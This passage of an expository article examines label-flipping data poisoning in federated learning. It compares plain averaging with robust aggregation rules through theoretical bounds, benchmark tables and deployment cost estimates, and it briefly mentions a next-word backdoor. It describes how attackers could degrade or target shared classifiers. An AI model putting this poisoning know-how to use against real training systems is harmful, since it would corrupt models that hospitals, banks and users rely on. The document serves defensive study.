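This error has length at most $\delta A$. A robust rule instead guarantees that its output lies within $\kappa\xi$ of the honest average, whatever the malicious participants send. Here $\kappa$ depends on the rule and on $\delta$. The guarantee weakens as $\xi$ grows, because a rule that reduces the influence of unusual updates also reduces the influence of honest participants with unusual data.

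Peng and colleagues then analyse how these errors affect training. They measure success by the squared length of the gradient of the honest participants' average loss, which is zero when no small change to the model would reduce that loss. After many iterations, this quantity settles at order $\delta^2A^2$ under averaging and $\kappa^2\xi^2$ under a robust rule.

They also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$ unless the server knows which participants are honest. The proof uses two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose eight of ten participants send one kind of update and two send another. The two may have poisoned labels, or they may be honest participants with unusual data, while two of the eight are malicious. The server receives the same ten updates and computes the same model in both situations, but the model that best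 fits the honest participants' data differs between them, so the server's model must be wrong in at least one.

Averaging reaches this limit if $A$ is at most of the order of $\xi$. Peng and colleagues prove that this condition holds for softmax regression, a classifier with only an output layer, when each honest participant holds data from a single class and no two of them share a class. With ten classes and nine honest participants, their proof guarantees only that $A$ is at most about eight times $\xi$, assuming that everyone's images are of similar brightness. In their experiments with data this uneven, $A$ and $\xi$ were close to each other, in neural networks as well as in softmax regression.

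### One class per participant

A robust rule can go wrong even without an attacker. For example, ten honest participants might each hold a different one of ten classes, while an untrained model gives every class a probability of 0.1. At the airplane output, the participant with airplanes has a gradient of −0.9 and the other nine have +0.1. The average is 0, which is correct because the model favours no class and sees all ten equally often. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end gives +0.1, because it discards the gradient from the only participant with airplanes. The median also gives +0.1, and both rules make the same error at the other nine outputs. Krum would keep one participant's update, so the model would train on a single class in that round.

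An eleventh participant now joins, who holds airplane images and labels them all as birds. The honest participants' average is still 0 at every output, so any other result is an error.

| | Airplane output | Bird output | Each of the other eight | Length of the whole error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.009 | −0.082 | +0.009 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.1 | −0.011 | +0.1 | 0.30 |

The trimmed mean is more accurate than the plain average at the bird output, where the attack is strongest, because it drops one of the two values of −0.9. But it is wrong by 0.1 at each of the other nine outputs, so its total error is more than three times that of the plain average. In this example, $A$ and $\xi$ are both 0.95, and the error of the plain average is exactly $\delta A$, or 0.95 divided by 11. The malicious participant's gradient at the outputs is identical to that of the honest participant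 who holds birds, so it is impossible to tell from these gradients alone which of the two has false labels.

### What the bounds mean

Peng and colleagues show how each rule's error bound depends on $\delta$ and $\xi$ when $A$ is of order $\xi$. The last four columns below show each expression divided by the one for plain averaging.

| Rule | Order of the bound | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.4 |
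|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 2.0 | 6.3 | 100 | no bound |

These figures give the order of the error bounds, not measured errors. A factor of 25 means that the proof places a much looser limit on the worst-case error when 40% of participants are malicious, not that a trimmed mean makes 25 times as many mistakes.

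The expressions also leave out constants, some of them large. The full bound for the trimmed mean also includes a factor of nine times the number of honest participants or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller. With nine honest participants and one malicious one, the bounds are about 8 times that of plain averaging for FABA, 127 times for the trimmed mean and 240 times for centred clipping. In the table, however, the trimmed mean has a smaller factor than FABA at this share of malicious participants.

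Centred clipping shows how loose such bounds can be. The proof sets the clipping radius at more than twice the largest distance between an honest update and the honest average. If no poisoned update is further from the honest average than the furthest honest update, centred clipping shortens nothing and returns the plain average. The two rules then give the same output, even though the bound for one is 240 times the bound for the other.

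Part of the gap comes from what each guarantee covers. The bounds for robust rules hold against participants who send anything at all, while the bound for averaging holds only against those whose gradients stay within $A$. Peng and colleagues prove that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ while $\delta$ is at most one third. Compared with the best guarantee that a robust rule could have, averaging therefore comes out ahead when

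$$A < \frac{\xi}{1-2\delta}$$

$A$ must be below $1.25\,\xi$ when 10% of participants are malicious, and below $2.5\,\xi$ when 30% are. When data are IID, $\xi$ is close to zero but $A$ is not, so the comparison favours robust rules.

### The experiments

Peng and colleagues tested the argument with ten participants, one of them malicious. They trained softmax regression and a small network with two 50-neuron layers on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The data were IID, mildly uneven, or so uneven that each participant held one class. In one attack, the malicious participant changed every label $b$ to $9-b$. In the other, it gave each image the label with the lowest probability under the current global model. Both attacks flip every class the participant holds, so with IID data they are meant to cause general damage.

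| Data | Softmax regression, MNIST | Two-layer network, MNIST | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | Averaging clearly worst | All rules close to an unattacked model | The same, except for centred clipping under the second attack |
| Mildly uneven | FABA and LFighter best | All rules close to an unattacked model | Averaging, FABA and LFighter best |
| One class each | Averaging best | Averaging best | Averaging best |

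Plain averaging clearly did best only when each participant held one class, and in that setting every rule did worse than a model trained without an attack. The trimmed mean failed on both networks. Averaging still generally did best on data split this unevenly when two or three of the ten participants were malicious.

The design of this last setting limits what it can show about label flipping. With ten classes and ten participants, the malicious participant held every image of its class, so the model was never trained on a correct label for that class. No aggregation rule could have taught the model to recognise it, and a perfect detector that excluded the participant would have left no examples of the class. The experiment therefore measures how well each rule preserves accuracy on the other nine classes, and averaging does best because it discards no participant's update.

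In a further experiment with the two-layer network, Peng and colleagues varied the unevenness in smaller steps. They drew each participant's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, in which a smaller parameter makes the mixes more uneven. They also varied the fraction of labels that the malicious participant flipped. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with no labels flipped and then with all flipped.

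| Dirichlet parameter | Averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4 → 94.2 | 93.9 → 93.8 | 94.1 → 94.2 | 94.2 → 94.4 | 94.3 → 93.7 |
| 0.1 | 94.1 → 83.3 | 92.5 → 83.1 | 94.0 → 94.3 | 91.7 → 94.5 | 91.3 → 80.5 |
| 0.05 | 94.7 → 85.7 | 93.2 → 89.5 | 89.8 → 93.8 | 86.2 → 93.7 | 87.6 → 81.1 |
| 0.03 | 94.3 → 83.1 | 93.0 → 81.5 | 86.3 → 74.4 | 85.2 → 94.0 | 85.2 → 75.1 |
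| 0.01 | 94.6 → 85.1 | 91.6 → 82.8 | 86.8 → 77.3 | 86.8 → 81.6 | 80.1 → 72.6 |

On the most uneven data, the trimmed mean scored 80.1% with no false labels, lower than plain averaging scored under the full attack. A defence can therefore lower the score more than the attack it guards against. Even LFighter and FABA lost about eight points on these data without an attack.

Plain averaging had the highest accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations that Peng and colleagues tested, but in only one of the six in which the malicious participant flipped all its labels. With a parameter between 0.03 and 0.1, LFighter's accuracy stayed at about 94% under this attack, while averaging fell to between 83% and 86%. Most of that fall occurred when the participant flipped the last fifth of its labels. At a parameter of 0.1, averaging scored 92.8% when the participant flipped 80% of its labels and 83.3% when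 it flipped them all. Losing one of ten classes would lower accuracy by about ten points, so the model may have stopped recognising a class for which the malicious participant held most of the examples. The published results cannot confirm this because they give only overall accuracy.

### Where the premises fail

The limit $A$ exists only if malicious participants run the standard program. A malicious participant that sends arbitrary numbers instead can make $A$ as large as it likes, and the error of the plain average grows with $A$. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) added one such participant to 28 honest ones on MNIST, and accuracy under plain averaging dropped from 96.7% to 9.6%, about the level of guessing. The argument for averaging therefore depends on preventing participants from altering the software.

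Peng and colleagues compare their result with a proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) that certain robust rules are optimal against data poisoning. The two results are compatible because Farhadkhani and colleagues let a poisoned participant disturb training without limit, while Peng and colleagues assume a limit. Which result applies depends on the model and the data. A classifier whose inputs are pixel values has bounded gradients at its output layer. The theorems do not establish whether the same limit holds for every deep network, but the measured distances stayed bounded in the networks that Peng and colleagues trained.

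The proofs also assume that every participant holds the same number of examples and takes part in every iteration. If the server selects only five participants and three of them are malicious, the malicious fraction $\delta$ is 0.6 in that round. The guarantees for robust rules then no longer apply, while the bound for averaging still applies but allows a large error.

A small gradient does not guarantee good recall on the source class either. Suppose one scan in 200 shows a disease and the model confidently classifies every one of these scans as healthy. For each of them, the gradient at the outputs is close to −1 for the disease and +1 for "healthy", so its length is about 1.4. Averaged over all scans, these gradients contribute only 0.007. The model is therefore almost fully trained by the measure used in the theorems, even though its recall on the disease is zero.

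The theorems also measure success on the honest participants' data, so a class whose examples are all held by malicious participants is not counted. Peng and colleagues' conclusion therefore applies to the model as a whole, not to a single attacked class. For single classes, Li and colleagues' results on uneven MNIST data are still a reason for caution about robust rules.

### Results from other benchmarks

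Chang and colleagues tested several aggregation rules with nearly as many malicious participants as each was supposed to tolerate. For Krum on MNIST, this meant 25 malicious participants and 28 honest ones. Label flipping did more damage there than any other attack they tried, but it lowered accuracy only from 93.3% to 89.9%. On their other three datasets, updates crafted to look almost normal damaged Krum more than flipped labels did.

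Krum also scored lower than averaging when nobody attacked, with 93.3% against 96.7% on MNIST and 72.1% against 93.3% on Purchase, a set of shopping records. In each round, Krum uses one participant's update and discards the rest.

Chang and colleagues propose that participants send predictions instead of model parameters. Each participant keeps its own model and uses it to label a public set of unlabelled examples. The server combines these predictions with a robust rule and returns the result, which participants train on along with their own data. A prediction has only one number per class, so honest participants agree more closely than they do on millions of parameters. With almost half the participants malicious, the strongest attack on MNIST was again label flipping, which lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 93.7%. The method needs suitable public data, and without an attack it was less accurate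 than averaging on CIFAR-10, at 80.1% compared with 88.4%.

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives each rule's average result against seven data-poisoning attacks. One attack flips labels and the other six plant backdoors, so the averages are of little use for judging how each rule handles flipped labels. They are more useful for judging how much uneven data worsens the results. The table shows results in percent on MNIST with one local iteration per round, first for IID and then for uneven data.

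| Rule | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.2 → 94.7 | 77.7 → 62.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.8 → 93.2 | 74.7 → 58.4 |
| Centred clipping | 95.1 → 91.0 | 76.9 → 53.2 |
| Median | 95.4 → 74.9 | 21.1 → 39.3 |
| Krum | 94.5 → 75.7 | 11.7 → 39.0 |

With IID data, the median and Krum blocked most attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. With uneven data, they still blocked more attacks than averaging did but lost about 20 points of accuracy. This loss more likely came from ignoring honest participants with unusual data, as in the example with one class each, than from the attacks. The attacks probably did not cause it, since averaging kept 94.7% accuracy under the same attacks.

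When participants trained for several iterations per round, the ranking of the rules on uneven data reversed. Accuracy was 92.1% with the median, 86.7% with Krum and 83.6% with averaging. Some of the backdoor attacks in the benchmark magnify their updates before sending them, which violates the assumption that protects averaging. The benchmark does not report each rule's result against label flipping alone, so it is unclear whether averaging would also have been less accurate than the other rules in that case.

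*Bucketing* is a proposed remedy for uneven data. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from one another than single updates do. But one poisoned update affects its whole group's average, so with groups of two, 20% of participants can affect up to 40% of the groups. In the same benchmark, bucketing combined with Krum had the highest average attack success rate on MNIST, at 81.2%, compared with 76.7% for plain averaging.

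Plain averaging also has the practical advantage of working with secure aggregation, because it needs only the sum of the updates. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FABA need the individual updates. Krum also compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 participants.

### Random noise as a defence

*Differential privacy* also limits what any participant can do. The server, or each participant, shortens updates that exceed a maximum length and adds random noise. This is meant to prevent anyone from learning from the model whether a particular person's data went into it, but it also limits poisoning, because a participant whose data have little effect on the model cannot do it much harm.

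The protection weakens quickly as the group of attackers grows. In its simplest form, the guarantee says that replacing one participant's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. For a group of $g$ participants, the factor is

$$e^{g\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that without an attack, training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that cannot recognise airplanes. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one malicious participant can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000. With ten, the upper limit is about 22,000 times the original chance, which is above 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Label-flipping attacks usually involve many participants who all make the same substitution, which is the case where the guarantee is weakest. Random noise also averages out over participants and rounds, but the attackers'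 shared push towards the target class does not.

Shortening updates does little on its own against label flipping. Jebreel and colleagues found that updates trained on flipped labels were almost exactly as long as honest ones, so any limit that shortened one kind would also have shortened the other.

Test results for defences that add noise are discouraging, though few involve flipped labels. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the average attack success rate on MNIST was 76.0% with CRFL, which limits the length of the model's parameter vector and adds noise, and 76.7% with plain averaging. The rate was 22.2% with FLAME, which also adds noise, but FLAME clusters updates too, and that probably accounts for most of the difference.

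The noise can also ruin the model. Chang and colleagues tried to protect each participant's whole dataset in a system with 32 participants that classified photographs of house numbers. Even at $\varepsilon = 100$, a very weak guarantee, the model was barely more accurate than guessing. They explain that the noise must be large when few participants share it, and mention earlier work that used 5,000 participants per round. When they protected only single examples, at $\varepsilon = 15.4$, the shared model reached 65.7% accuracy, while participants who trained alone reached 87%. The strongest attack they tested then reduced the shared model's accuracy to 4.5%.

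Wei and colleagues consider it a mistake to add the same amount of noise throughout training, and propose varying the amount as training proceeds. One problem with constant noise is that the gap between honest and flipped gradients grows. Late in training, noise strong enough to hide the flipped updates would hide the honest ones first.

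## Whether deployed systems are exposed

Experiments on label flipping typically make between 2% and 50% of participants malicious. Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so even 2% would mean 20 million phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that no realistic attacker could control that many, and that commercial federated systems are therefore much safer than the research literature suggests. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs some of the largest such systems.

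Zhang and colleagues list three commercial uses of federated learning: next-word and emoji prediction in Gboard, personalisation of Apple's assistant Siri, and credit ratings for small businesses at the Chinese bank WeBank. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that deployed applications used in 2021. Google has added protections to its keyboard training, including device attestation, limits on how often a phone takes part and differential privacy, but none of these checks whether a label is correct.

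### The argument from scale

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the cost of controlling devices limits how many participants an attacker could compromise. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each, rent a network of hijacked phones or compromise a popular app. For model poisoning, which manipulates updates directly, the attacker would also have to break into each phone's software, avoid anti-malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with changing training tasks. Someone with that much access could instead steal logins or commit bank fraud. The researchers therefore put the realistic maximum at 0.01% of participants for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which doesn't require breaking into the software.

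They also argue that an attacker who controls only data can do less harm per device than one who writes the update directly, because no dataset can produce some updates. For example, the gradient of $\max(x, y)$ with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update can enter any number.

The argument also assumes that the server selects a small fraction of a huge population in each round, so few malicious participants take part. Its last premise is that simple defences, such as limiting the length of updates or the number of examples per participant, deal with the damage they still do.

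Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this on three datasets divided unevenly among thousands of simulated participants. The table shows the results for data poisoning under plain averaging when 0.1% of participants were malicious.

| Dataset | Participants | Selected per round | Rounds | Malicious participants | Accuracy, without → with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters, 62 classes) | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 34 | 83.4% → 81.4% |
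| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 1 | 86.6% → 85.1% |
| Purchase (100 classes) | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 5 | 85.4% → 85.3% |

The malicious participants flipped labels in every class, and each trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest participant had roughly 20 to 50 examples. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack had a negligible effect even when 1% of participants were malicious and each held 1,000 times as many examples as an honest one. When the system used a defensive aggregation rule and 1% of participants were malicious, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most cases.

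The paper's introduction gives a loss of two points on FEMNIST, but a later section gives about five. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service, so by their own standard a five-point loss would matter. They measure damage by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. This suits an operator who can identify and release the best checkpoint, but it hides damage that appears only in some rounds.

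### Few attackers in a large round

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to sampling, because many rounds contain no malicious participants. In their simulations with 0.1% of participants malicious, only about 5% of rounds on FEMNIST and 2.5% on the other datasets would contain any. Google's keyboard training has used rounds of 6,500 devices. If 0.1% of devices were malicious and all devices were equally available, such a round would include 6.5 malicious devices on average, and almost every round would include at least one.

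This changes the explanation more than the conclusion. In rounds this large, the system is protected because malicious updates make up only 0.1% of the average. If every participant holds the same amount of each class, only 0.1% of the source class carries a false label. In Tolpegin and colleagues' 2020 experiments, even a malicious share of 2% hardly affected the source class. The argument from scale is therefore also convincing for targeted attacks on common classes in very large systems, although Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test targeted attacks.

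It is weaker for rare classes. Suppose only 0.5% of participants hold any examples of a class. If the malicious 0.1% are all among them and each hold as many of those examples as the others, they can flip the labels on 20% of that class. In the small rounds of the 2020 experiments, flipping that share lowered recall by more than 20 points for some classes.

### What untargeted tests leave out

Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study untargeted attacks because these affect every user and can go unnoticed for a long time. Their conclusions are therefore about overall accuracy. In an appendix, they acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences.

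The choice of measure explains much of the apparent conflict with earlier research. The 2020 attacks with 10% of participants malicious would also seem negligible if judged only by overall accuracy. If FEMNIST's 62 classes were equally common, a model could misclassify every example of one class and lose only 1.6 points of accuracy. The attack on FEMNIST flipped labels in all classes, so its two-point loss was probably spread across many of them, but overall accuracy alone cannot confirm this.

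The recommended defences have the same limitation. A cap on dataset size stops a participant from contributing thousands of fabricated examples, but not from relabelling the 50 images it already has. A limit on the length of updates helps against the oversized updates in these experiments, but would barely affect updates from ordinary label flipping, which are about as long as those from honest participants.

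Operators still have good reasons to prefer simple defences. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy both with plain averaging and with a limit on update length, but only 46.9% with Krum. Adopting Krum to prevent a loss of one or two percentage points would therefore reduce accuracy by almost 40 points.

### Small populations and fake accounts

The 0.1% limit comes from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of real attackers. A percentage also doesn't show that an attack costs more in a larger system. The table shows how many malicious phones an attacker would have to add to an honest population, and what the phones for a 10% share would cost at $25 each.

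| Honest participants | Phones needed for 0.1% | Phones needed for 10% | Price of a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | 111 million | $2.8 billion |
| 4.2 million | 4,200 | 467,000 | $11.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,111 | $28,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 111 | $2,800 |

These prices exclude electricity, internet connections and the work of operating the phones, and the $25 estimate dates from 2021. Even so, cost strongly deters an attack on Gboard but only weakly deters one on an app with 10,000 users. Shejwalkar and colleagues count systems with as few as 1,000 devices as realistic examples of federated learning across devices, and in a system that small, one device makes up 0.1% of the total.

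If the server accepts accounts without checking that each belongs to a separate, genuine device, the attacker doesn't need to buy phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators have solved this problem. They argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. This is sensible advice, but their conclusion then holds only if those checks work. They cite a news report that Facebook closed 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows how many an open service can attract. However, a fake social media account is much easier to create than a phone that passes attestation.

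### Systems with a few organisations

*Federated Learning and Network Security* (Busnel and Lavaur, 2025) describes how training across organisations differs from training across devices. The table combines this comparison with the one by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

| | Many devices | Few organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 |
| Selected in each round | A small fraction | All |
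| Data per participant | Little | Much more |
| Availability | Unreliable | Reliable |
| Share held by one malicious participant | At most about 0.1% | 1% to 50% |
| Who can inspect the labels | Only the user | The organisation that holds them |
| Main deterrent | The cost of controlling many devices | Contracts and legal liability |

One malicious hospital among ten is 10% of participants, a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. Its share is the same in every round because all ten hospitals always take part. If they hold similar data, it can flip only 10% of a class, and the damage should be modest. The danger is greatest when the malicious hospital resembles the specialist centre in the earlier example.

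Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had a negligible effect on training across 50 organisations, even with plain averaging. However, their attackers were users, such as bank customers, who supplied false data to honest organisations. The researchers spread these users evenly across the organisations or concentrated them in a few. In one example, 50 malicious users supplied all the data of a single organisation, or 2% of participants. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a group of ten in which one organisation is itself malicious. It provides no evidence about a class that one organisation mostly controls, because every organisation in the simulation had the same number of users.

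The case for trusting organisations relies more on law than on these experiments. Organisations know their partners, sign binding contracts with them, and have professional staff to maintain their software. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an outside attacker would have to remain inside a bank's systems for a long time to manipulate its updates, while an organisation that attacked its partners would risk breaching its contract or facing criminal charges. They contrast this with large, widely reported data breaches, in which intruders stole information but did not change the infrastructure.

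These arguments are stronger against model poisoning than against label flipping. An intruder or dishonest employee needs to change the labels in a database only once, because the organisation's own software will train on them in every later round. Contracts also deter only those who expect to be caught. Competing partners, such as banks, may have a reason to weaken a shared model they don't depend on.

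Audits would make contracts easier to enforce. If an organisation has flipped one in ten labels in a class, an independent expert who checks 30 randomly chosen examples of that class has a 96% chance ($1 - 0.9^{30}$) of finding at least one false label. The sample must also include records with the target label, because examples that the organisation has relabelled no longer appear under their true class. Some errors are normal, so the expert would also have to compare the result with other organisations' error rates. Hospitals could agree to such checks under confidentiality rules.

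### Evidence from intrusion detection

Research on network intrusion detection examines the few-organisation setting more closely. An *intrusion detection system* classifies network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. Companies can use federated learning to train a shared detector without revealing their traffic. Busnel and Lavaur point out that poisoning could help an attacker evade the finished detector or exhaust security staff with false alarms. An attacker who wants to get one kind of malware past every partner's detector has a clear reason to target a single class.

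Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2024) found in *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* that label flipping can significantly harm these detectors, and that targeted attacks are especially effective. In a longer version, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025), they report that the effects range from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the training settings and the dataset, and that uneven data make the attacks hard to counter. These results suggest that no single verdict on safety applies to all such systems.

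*Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* (Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors for internet-connected devices such as cameras and sensors. With few malicious participants, accuracy fell by 10.53%, mainly because of errors in the targeted classes. *WeiDetect* (2025) shows that an average can hide large changes in a single class. Its proposed defence improved recall on the attacked class by up to 70%, but the overall F1 score by only 1% to 14%.

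The results in *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) look more reassuring. Three organisations jointly trained a detector of network attacks, and one of them flipped 60% of its labels. That organisation's own detection accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the global model's accuracy stayed stable without any defence. The server pooled decision trees instead of averaging parameters, so the trees from the two honest organisations probably outvoted the poisoned ones. Muallem and colleagues note that the result does not extend to federated averaging. The types of attack were also unevenly distributed among the organisations, so stable overall accuracy could hide a loss on a type found mainly in the malicious organisation's data.

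*Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2025) concludes that label flipping by one of ten participants does not significantly affect the global model, but the paper's figures don't support this. On one dataset, the model's accuracy was 96.8% without an attack, 4.3% when the participant flipped 1% of its labels, 96.8% at 3%, 3.2% at 10% and 92.0% at 25%. Label flipping could not plausibly make accuracy collapse and recover twice as the share of flipped labels rises.

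The model may have been giving every record the same answer. It had only two possible answers, and its scores of 96.8% and 3.2% add up to exactly 100%. If one class made up 96.8% of the test data, a model that always gave the same answer would get one of these scores or the other, depending on the answer. The participants' average loss without an attack was 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a model that considers both classes equally likely. The model had probably learned very little before the attack, so the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

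### Models without clear classes

The usual description of label flipping fits Gboard's next-word prediction less well than it fits intrusion detection. Each word in the vocabulary is technically a class, so an attacker could replace one word with another wherever it appears as the next word. But several words can reasonably follow the same phrase, so even a good model often fails to predict the one the user types. Recall for a single word is therefore low even without an attack, which makes a drop hard to interpret.

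An attacker is more likely to care about what the model suggests after a particular phrase. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted this kind of backdoor in a next-word model, with a success rate above 90%. That attack manipulated the updates directly, so it does not show that false text alone would work as well.

When participants train a model to write whole answers, the training examples have no single label to flip. The closest equivalent would be for a group of participants to pair one kind of question with the same wrong answer. Testing for this would require scoring each kind of question separately, because an average over all questions could hide the damage.

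### Mistakes, malice and real incidents

All the losses in these studies come from simulated attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues had to use public datasets because the data in commercial systems are private. They cite news reports of stolen passwords and fake accounts, but no case of someone poisoning a deployed federated model.

A lack of known cases is consistent with the view that such attacks require too many resources and achieve too little, but also with the possibility that they go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without an attack. A loss confined to one class is even easier to miss. An operator that did notice such a loss could not check the participants' labels, and might prefer not to publish its findings.

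Even a confirmed loss would not prove that anyone intended it. Suppose one of ten hospitals uses an outdated rule and consistently records one disease as another. Its updates would be the same as if it had flipped the labels on purpose, and so would the harm to the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the server cannot distinguish deliberate corruption from accidental failures.

The argument that attacks are too expensive does not apply to such mistakes, which take no money to make. They are also most likely to do harm in small groups of organisations that each hold a large share of the data, where attackers are supposedly least likely. An organisation's labelling rule affects every record in the same way, whereas phone users' mistakes are scattered.

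Intent does matter for what happens next. A hospital that made a mistake can correct its labels and rejoin the training, so its partners still benefit from its data. A malicious one may flip them again. Investigators could compare the hospital's records with its written labelling rules, check when the labels changed and who changed them, and see whether the errors stop once staff know about them. Most of this evidence would be at the hospital, so partners who want to be able to investigate need a contract that gives them access to it before training begins.
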